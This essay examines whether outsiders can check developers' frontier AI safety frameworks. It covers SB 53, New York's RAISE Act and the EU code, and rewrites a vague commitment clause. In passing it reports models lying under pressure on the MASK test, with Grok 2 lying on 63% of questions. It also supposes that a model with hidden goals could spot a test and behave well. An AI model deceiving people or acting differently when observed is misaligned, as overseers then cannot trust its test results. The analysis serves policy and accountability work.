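# What makes developer-written AI safety frameworks reviewable by outsiders after the fact

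## Frontier safety frameworks and what it takes to review one later

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's written account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. These risks are mostly catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or a model that its developer can no longer control. Developers write these frameworks themselves, and at first did so voluntarily. Under some newer laws, including California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), the state can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. Someone then has to determine whether the developer followed its framework, perhaps long after a model's release.

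### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The names differ (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but in most of them the developer names a level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold, and promises to act when a model reaches it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these if-then commitments. If tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, for instance, the developer will tighten security and monitor the model's use in real time. OpenAI has two such levels. A model at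 the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development.

METR divides the documents into nine parts:

| Part | What the developer writes down | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the model itself | 11 |
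| Deployment safeguards | Protection against misuse of the model once people can use it | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it would hold back a release because safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it would stop work on the model for the same reason | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How its tests will avoid underestimating the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
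| Accountability | Who, inside and outside, oversees the framework | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the text | 12 |

All twelve companies plan to revise their frameworks, and only eight say when they would stop developing a model. A later reviewer should therefore expect the wording to have changed, and should not assume that any version said when development would stop.

The practice spread through an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds at which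 a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

To allow for outside scrutiny, the drafters also specified that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and that signatories should explain what part, if any, outsiders play in judging whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. Around the end of 2025, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had not published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

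### Compliance and adequacy

An after-the-fact review is an outsider's judgement, made after a decision, of whether the company followed its framework. It assesses compliance rather than adequacy, which is whether the framework was good enough, and a company can comply with an inadequate framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, and also count how a company implements its framework as part of adequacy.

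xAI, the maker of the Grok models, followed a framework that critics thought nearly worthless. Its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025) made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test with 1,000 questions. A tester first puts the model in a position where a lie would be useful, for example as a zoo's marketing assistant whom a customer asks about living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the same thing neutrally, and counts a lie if the model contradicts its neutral answer. A model card, or system card, is the report that a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 scored 0.43, so xAI met this criterion.

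*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, mainly objects that MASK measures lying under instruction, which has little to do with whether a model pursues hidden goals of its own. A model with such goals might notice the test and behave well. The limit would be far too high even on a better test, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%. These criticisms seem right, but they don't affect whether xAI complied with its framework for Grok 4.

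Six days after the framework appeared, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a MASK score of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI wrote that the score raised no serious concern because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the criterion, as worded, contains no exception for coding models, so xAI appears to have broken even this weak commitment. AI Lab Watch noticed the mismatch, and The Information reported it as a violation in the week that California's governor signed SB 53.

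Clear examples of a developer breaking a strong commitment are harder to find, and the nearest candidate is disputed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under the Preparedness Framework this classification required safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions), and that OpenAI evaded the requirement. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. No independent body was responsible for deciding whether OpenAI had broken the commitment or the commitment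 had never applied.

Compliance is the easier of the two to judge because the reviewer doesn't have to assess how dangerous a model is. But the value of a compliance finding depends on what the framework requires. As Gallagher points out, a company with an undemanding framework will pass an audit. Developers that face fines for breaking their promises also have a reason to promise less.

### Regulation through the company's own plan

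Scholars of regulation called this kind of law "management-based regulation" well before anyone applied the term to AI. The government requires each company to write and follow its own plan for controlling a risk, whereas technology-based rules prescribe the technology and performance-based rules prescribe the result. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield write in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that a company is liable to a penalty if it fails to make the plan or follow it.

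In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue that the approach can work well where companies differ greatly and regulators find it hard to measure the harm directly. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think AI fits that description. They argue that the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, so the law should put it on a flexible leash held by a human.

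American food safety rules, by contrast, let inspectors check whether a company followed its plan. Under the US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rules, a meat or poultry plant must identify where in its process contamination can occur, set a limit for each critical point, and decide how to check that limit. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but the plant must keep extensive records, and inspectors may read the plan and all related records and take their own samples. Coglianese and Lazer observe that only some management-based schemes make companies document their compliance or submit to outside review. Without such requirements, a government can oblige a company to follow a plan but have no way to find out whether it did.

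### Six questions, in order

A reviewer who wants to reach a finding about an AI developer has to answer six questions.

1. Did the developer have a duty to comply? A voluntary framework, which a developer keeps by choice, may create no legal duty at all. A statutory framework, which it publishes to satisfy a law, usually does.

2. What did the text require? In its August 2025 framework xAI promised that its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. AI Lab Watch pointed out that xAI had not specified whether this includes questions with a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat the safeguards. One model could pass on the first reading and fail on the second.

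3. Which text was in force? Anthropic published versions 3.0 to 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists a version 3.4. The August framework is no longer xAI's current one either, since xAI (2025) issued another on 31 December.

4. What did the developer do? Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it shipped an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the watchdog group the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further ones. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the new mode had been running on that model all along. Outsiders could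 not tell which model they had been using.

5. Can the reviewer see the evidence? Homewood and colleagues sort it into structural information (organisation charts, public statements), procedural (internal reports), operational (staff interviews) and technical (code, monitoring systems). Outsiders mostly get the public part of the structural kind, and even that can shift. AI Lab Watch found that xAI had deleted a paragraph about tests by the UK AI Security Institute from the Grok 4 model card a day or two after publication, without changing the "last updated" date.

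6. What legal test applies? Someone has to say what counts as a breach and what else a claimant must prove. Even for SB 53, with its explicit fines, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, consider it legally unclear what a violation is.

An invented case shows how each gap can make a review fail. A developer called Larkfield has promised to "complete external red-teaming", in which outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, before releasing any model that reaches its biology threshold. It releases such a model on 10 June. In September, a former employee says that the experts had finished only half of their programme.

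If no law or contract makes the framework binding, Larkfield may be able to admit all of this and owe nothing. If a statute does bind it, Larkfield can still claim that two weeks of testing was "complete", because the framework doesn't define the word. Even with a definition, the reviewer cannot tell which promise governed the release, because Larkfield dropped the word "external" at some point in June and nobody kept dated copies. If the date were settled, the reviewer's only account of the testing would still be a summary that Larkfield's lawyers wrote in October. A log from June exists, but the reviewer is a newspaper and cannot make Larkfield hand it over. A judge who had the log would still need to know what the claimant must prove. A breach may be enough for a regulator to impose a fine, whereas an injured person would probably have to show that the missing tests caused the injury.

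### Who is asking

The newspaper's trouble with the log would not stop a court, which can usually order a company to produce documents. But a court is limited to one dispute about one past decision, and because it has to reach a verdict, it needs a rule precise enough to apply.

A regulator works more continuously. It may want to act before anyone is harmed, or to see whether small lapses recur across several releases, and for those purposes a steady supply of records is more useful than one exhaustive disclosure after an accident. It can also receive material that would be dangerous to publish. The Seoul signatories allowed themselves to withhold details from the public where disclosure would raise risks or reveal too much commercial information, but said they would still share more with trusted actors, including their home governments.

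Members of the public cannot compel companies to disclose anything, so they depend on what companies choose or are required to publish. Occasionally that is enough to check a commitment, as when anyone could compare Grok Code Fast 1's score with xAI's limit because xAI had committed to a figure on a public test and then published the result. But METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, are unusual in relying so heavily on numerical benchmarks. For most other commitments, the public needs someone it trusts to check on its behalf. Homewood and colleagues propose an independent reviewer. In one of their middle options, the company publishes the overall result and key stakeholders privately receive a summary report. Company insiders might want that report too, since board members and employees on other projects often cannot see whether their own company follows its framework.

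By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning reviews of their compliance with their frameworks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described external assessments of compliance as limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. They cite a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and they expect adherence to the frameworks to vary between companies too. They also write that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks, so governments do not seem much better placed than the public to assess compliance.

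## Laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws based on safety frameworks, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which John Bailey wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's SB 53 came first, and New York has since rewritten its law to match most of it. Illinois also requires audits.

### Who SB 53 covers and what they must write

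Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only the largest training runs reach that figure, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Only a "large" frontier developer must have a framework, meaning one whose gross revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. However dangerous its model, a developer with combined revenue of $450 million in 2026 could therefore publish a framework in 2027 and break it without violating SB 53's duty to comply.

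SB 53 requires the framework to address catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing these risks, a promise about something else, such as political bias, is arguably not enforceable under SB 53 even if the developer puts it in the same document.

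California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics. Most are familiar from the voluntary frameworks: capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, the review before a release or extensive internal use, third-party assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, internal governance, and updates to the framework. The others are the use of national, international and industry standards, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The list does not include conditions for halting development, so a developer can leave them out of the framework that California enforces. Eight of the twelve companies in METR's survey had written such a condition voluntarily.

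SB 53 sets no standard for any of the ten topics. A company chooses its own standards and methods and must then follow them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank. The lack of set standards was deliberate. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits and a way to shut a model down completely, with penalties of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It would also have barred the release of models that failed defined safety tests, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*.

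### Breaches and false statements

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Implementing and complying are probably separate duties. A company that never sets up a safety committee its framework provides for has failed to implement the framework, while one that sets up the committee but releases a model without consulting it as promised has failed to comply.

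The penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and doesn't mention harm or intent. To win a penalty against Larkfield, the invented developer that released a model with its external red-teaming half finished, California's Attorney General would have to prove what the framework required and that Larkfield had not done it. Going by the clause's wording, the Attorney General would not have to prove that the missing tests hurt anyone or that Larkfield skipped them on purpose.

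SB 53 also bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who announces that testing is complete without asking the testers may sincerely believe it, but would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

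This exception covers only statements. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may have a defence against the charge of misleading the public, but SB 53 contains no such defence against the charge of breaching the framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI replied that its own wording was ambiguous. If such wording were in a statutory framework, the ambiguity might well excuse a statement that the company had complied, but a court would still have to decide what the words required before ruling on the charge of breach.

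Large developers can't easily avoid making statements about compliance, because they must publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework. If Larkfield had not finished its red-teaming but reported that it had, it could face one charge over the missing tests and another over the report. If it didn't mention red-teaming, the report might be deficient.

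### What a breach costs

SB 53 sets a penalty for large frontier developers of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks the law, but the law sets no penalty for it.

The maximum penalty for a serious breach depends on what counts as a "violation", which SB 53 does not define. If Larkfield skipped five promised tests before one release, the Attorney General might count one violation or five, so the maximum would be $1 million or $5 million. Either sum is small for a leading developer. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

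Enforcement also depends on one office, the Attorney General's, which has consumer protection, antitrust, environmental and civil rights cases to pursue too, as Stanford Law School's article points out. In a critique of SB 53 as a model for federal law, ARI adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so cases will have to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's own suspicions. ARI warns that only fairly egregious breaches may lead to action. People harmed by an AI model cannot sue for the SB 53 penalty, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

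### New York's RAISE Act and the European code

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), closely follows California's law in many respects.

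The amendments removed a test of whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. The original text, excerpted on the legal database Counsel Stack, required a large developer to have appropriate safeguards against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum reports that it also barred the developer from deploying a model that posed such a risk. A court could therefore have found a violation even if the developer had fully followed its own plan. The original maximum fines were also ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

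What remains is close to SB 53:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics |
| Duty to follow it | Must implement it and comply with it | The same |
| Maximum fine for a breach | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
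| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Who can add rules on frameworks | No agency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the official text of the section on frameworks, includes the words "in detail." Because of those words, New York's Attorney General has a clearer argument than California's that a developer breaks the law simply by publishing a vague framework.

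The new office could perhaps strengthen that argument by defining "in detail". The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) authorises it to adopt rules to implement the act and to consider further reporting and publication requirements. The bill's examples all concern information, such as sending frameworks to the office, so a rule setting a minimum level of safety might exceed this power. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of its costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

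New York is still setting up enforcement of the RAISE Act. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, and the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). By then the office had opened registration for large developers.

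Gallagher describes the obligations in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as similar to those in the two state laws, but they apply only to companies that sign. In the safety and security chapter, signatories commit to write and implement a framework that sets out tiers of risk and the safeguards for each. The binding duty is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they have signed the code. A signatory that departs from its framework therefore gives the European Commission evidence of a possible violation of the Act, but unlike in California, the departure is not a separate offence. As adopted in 2024, the Act let the Commission impose fines from 2 August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with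 a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

### Whether Congress will override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

Federal politicians have proposed pre-empting state AI laws several times. In 2025, Republican lawmakers tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, but Congress removed it (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). In March 2026, the White House recommended pre-emption without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks (Gallagher). A bipartisan draft by two House members would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of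 state laws*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress has passed none of these proposals, so the state laws remain in force.

The proposals would affect reviewers very differently. Pre-emption alone would make statutory frameworks voluntary again. Under a duty of care, the main question would be whether the developer had been careful enough, and its framework would be only one piece of evidence.

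Tran also describes a cooperative clause in SB 53 that lets California accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own. The clause covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, so a developer that used it would still have to follow its framework.

The federal government can affect releases without a new statute. ARI's blueprint describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, some release decisions now depend on criteria that outsiders can't check.

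### The incentive to promise less

The state laws enforce only the promises a developer has written down. Suppose Larkfield had promised to "use outside experts where appropriate" instead of promising to complete external red-teaming. Releasing the same model after the same unfinished tests would have been just as dangerous to the public, but it probably wouldn't have violated the framework. This presumably gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises in the next version of their frameworks.

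The fine alone gives developers only a weak reason to promise less. If Larkfield has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking the firmer promise, and the Attorney General has a 1 in 5 chance of then discovering and proving the breach, the expected penalty at the maximum fine for one violation is $20,000 (0.1 × 0.2 × $1 million). That is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Gallagher argues that the fine is too small to deter breaches, but a fine that small should not scare developers into making vaguer promises either. If they are promising less because of the law, they probably fear something else more, such as a public finding of breach, the use of that finding in other lawsuits, or having to delay a release to keep a promise.

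The main evidence that this is happening is Anthropic's response to SB 53. According to Gallagher, shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher says the statutory framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Given the incentive, we would expect this, particularly from a company that had endorsed the bill. But this is one case, described by a critic, and a company might have other reasons to keep its voluntary policy separate, such as the freedom to experiment with it.

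Another of Gallagher's examples fits the theory less well. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. That commitment was in its voluntary policy, so Anthropic is unlikely to have dropped it for fear of being fined for breaking its statutory framework. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created great pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Competition might have led Anthropic to drop the commitment even if SB 53 had never passed.

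ARI argues that SB 53 allows a company to say, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. The bill's history gives this some support. A California State Assembly committee wrote that an earlier version required developers to explain "whether and how" they did certain things, which suggests that they could answer that they didn't. But the final text has only "how", and it defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. The Attorney General could argue that a statement that the company does nothing is not a framework because it contains no protocols. That argument would probably fail against a document that contained even minimal protocols.

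The ban on false statements may also make companies say less. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary, one reader warned that companies would now avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The summary's writer replied that they can't stay silent, because they have to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. The reader answered that nothing requires them to discuss the subject in podcasts and blog posts. Both seem to be right. A cautious company might also stop answering the kind of question that Google's spokesperson answered about Deep Think, and reviewers could lose useful information.

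### Who should set the minimum

Many critics of SB 53 want someone other than the developer to set minimum standards. Gallagher's model is financial accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules for American public companies. An auditor can therefore check a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. Gallagher argues that auditing AI developers will achieve little until they have something similar.

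One criticism, in Stanford Law School's article, is that developers must describe what they do but do not have to prove that it works. The article's comparisons are financial disclosure, which did not prevent the 2008 crash, and nutritional labels, which have not solved obesity. These comparisons are only partly fair, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, whereas a food company does not have to follow a health plan it prints on the packet. But the criticism holds for any developer that describes very little in its framework.

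Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, defends the law for not prescribing specific standards. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. Tran lists him among several opponents of SB 1047 who praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic. AEI's report similarly supports starting with mandatory disclosure, because detailed rules could not keep up with the technology.

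xAI's limit on dishonesty shows what could go wrong with prescription. If a legislature had adopted that limit as a legal minimum in 2025, every developer might now have to pass a test that critics think measures the wrong thing.

Gallagher concedes that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that this doesn't justify leaving the job to the companies that must meet them. Expert private bodies could write the standards under government licence, as Clark and Hadfield have proposed. A defender of SB 53 could answer that no such body exists yet, and that accounting standards are based on long practice in recording transactions, whereas AI researchers still disagree about what their tests measure.

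A ban on "unreasonable risk," like the one in New York's original law, would not go out of date, because courts can apply a reasonableness standard to any technology. But developers could not easily tell in advance what it required, and Hochul's complaint about specificity seems to apply to it. A precise minimum would be clearer to developers but more likely to become obsolete.

Ball's objection has less force against a law that only specifies what a framework must include. Such a law could require every framework to state a threshold, the test for it, and what the company will do when a model reaches it. Legislators could write this rule without predicting the technology, and a framework that attached no safeguards to its risk tiers would violate it. A developer could still set its threshold uselessly high, so someone would also have to judge whether the commitments are adequate.

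### A federal minimum that cannot fall

ARI's blueprint would require each framework to cover five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, the developer would have to explain how it tests and why the tests are sufficient, set thresholds in terms of a model's behaviour or test results, and state when it will notify federal authorities. It would also have to specify when it would stop development or deployment, which SB 53 does not require. The blueprint applies to companies that meet the computing threshold and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, even if they have little revenue.

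A federal regulator would then set and periodically revise minimum standards for the substance of the frameworks, drawing on developers' practice, government analysis and independent research. It could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but the margin of safety could never fall below that of the previous cycle. A developer could still revise its framework as long as it met the minimum standards. Government examiners would check compliance and adequacy separately. Accredited private verifiers might eventually take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

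ARI would leave much of the state legislation in place. Complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state requirement only if the rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. States could require more, and compliance would not give developers immunity from lawsuits. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

The blueprint would stop developers from promising less than the minimum, but it gives them little reason to promise more, since the regulator could still penalise them for breaking any extra commitment. It might even discourage them from developing stronger safeguards, because once one developer demonstrates such a safeguard, the regulator can make it compulsory in a later cycle, and the rule on safety margins would make the higher standard hard to reverse. Some developers would presumably keep quiet about what they can do, though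 one that had already paid for a safeguard might welcome its rivals being forced to adopt it.

The proposal also depends on the regulator understanding the technology well enough to set the minimum, which Ball doubts. ARI thinks the government can maintain this expertise with dedicated funding and special hiring powers, but expects that the government probably could not examine every developer continuously on its own.

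## Wording a commitment so that a breach can be shown

A reviewer can show a breach only if the commitment rules something out. Many commitments in current frameworks rule out very little. For example, a developer that promises "appropriate measures" can do almost anything and still claim to have kept the promise.

A commitment that an outsider can test has up to eight parts: the event that triggers it, the measurement, the threshold, the person responsible, the strength of the verb, the deadline, the consequence of crossing the threshold, and the exceptions.

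### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has this clause in its framework:

> Larkfield may test its most advanced models for significant cyber capabilities and will take appropriate action where necessary.

It is hard to think of anything Larkfield could do that would clearly break this clause. The word "may" allows it to test nothing. If it finds that a model can hack into banks and releases the model with a warning to users, it can call the warning "appropriate action". The table rewrites the clause one part at a time.

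| Part | New wording | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | Larkfield must test | A model with no test results |
| Trigger | every new model before anyone outside the company can use it | A customer's access log from before the test |
| Measurement | on all 40 tasks in version 2 of its cyber test, in five separate runs, with the model's refusals switched off. | A test log that covers only 34 tasks |
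| Threshold | If the model solves 20 or more tasks in any run, or the test gives no valid result, Larkfield must treat it as cyber-capable. | A score of 23 for a model that Larkfield did not treat as cyber-capable |
| Consequence | Larkfield must not release a cyber-capable model until outside experts have attacked its safeguards for 200 hours and Larkfield has fixed every flaw they rate as serious. | An invoice for 90 hours, or a serious flaw still open on release day |
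| Deadline | Larkfield must finish the cyber test 14 days before release. | The date on the last test log |
| Person | The head of safety must sign the results and the release decision. | A missing signature, or one from after the release |
| Exception | The chief executive may shorten the 14 days, and nothing else, by publishing the reasons before release. | A late test and no published reasons |

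Each change removes one excuse but leaves others. If Larkfield "must" test its "most advanced" models, it can still claim that a particular model wasn't one of them. If the clause covers every new model, Larkfield can still run two easy tasks and call that a test. Even the full version doesn't define "new", so Larkfield could describe its next model as an update to the old one.

The verb matters most because a weak one commits the developer to nothing, whatever the rest of the sentence says. In its August 2025 framework, xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". It also listed steps it "may" take if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, such as notifying the police or shutting a system down, so it could take none of these steps and still comply.

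Stronger verbs do not always create a firm commitment. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions OpenAI's document demands, encourages or merely allows, and its title states the conclusion. The framework's main table uses the word "require" six times, but the column containing those requirements is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that assesses safeguards.

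A commitment that sets a limit on a test score also needs to specify how the test is run and scored. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of breaking into web applications, because of technical trouble with the rest. It measured how often the model succeeded on a single attempt, averaged over three runs. On another set of hacking challenges, it counted a success if the model solved the challenge at least once in 12 attempts. Both methods are reasonable, but a model with a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would score about 10% by the first and about 72% by the second (1 − 0.9¹²). That model would be under a 50% limit by one method and over it by the other, so the clause needs to state the number of attempts.

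Exceptions are easier to check if the developer has to announce when it uses one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders would struggle to check the judgement about overall risk, but if they found out that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards without announcing it, they could easily show the breach.

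### How specific current frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% (the framework does not mention the matter) to 100% (exemplary), and they scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

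The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the overall score:

| Group | What it covers | Median | Best in class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and modelling how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and the measures and thresholds that follow | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
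| Risk governance | Who decides, who oversees and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

The best-in-class column combines the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion, so a developer could reach 54% by copying the best parts of its competitors' frameworks. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI was second with 33%, and Cohere was last with 8%.

These medians and best-in-class scores come from the summary of the latest version. The results section of that version gives lower best-in-class scores, 28% for risk analysis and 51% overall. The summary's figures are more plausible because OpenAI alone scored 28% for risk analysis, and a combination of every company's best parts should normally score higher than the best single company.

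Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies qualified their commitments to major steps, including a pause in development, with phrases like "as appropriate", and left it unclear who had the final say. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%.

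The gap between typical and best practice is widest for governance. This is encouraging, because a company can write down who makes a decision without new science. Thresholds are harder to improve by copying, since even the best parts of the twelve frameworks combined reach only 39% for risk analysis.

The scores are only a rough guide to whether a reviewer could prove a breach, because they measure how fully a framework describes risk management. A company gets credit for stating a threshold even if it is far too high. xAI scored 16% overall, yet its limit on dishonesty was one of the easiest commitments in the industry to check.

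The rankings also depend on what the scorer looks for. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (21% to 20%), partly because Google relied more on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. For Anthropic, the researchers scored the voluntary policy before its 2026 revision, because it was more comprehensive than the statutory one. Anthropic's 34% therefore probably overstates how much California can enforce.

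### A clear limit and an open exception

xAI's limit on dishonesty had a trigger, a measurement and a threshold in a single sentence. For "system deployment", the company's criterion was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". Grok Code Fast 1, at 71.9%, was far over this limit.

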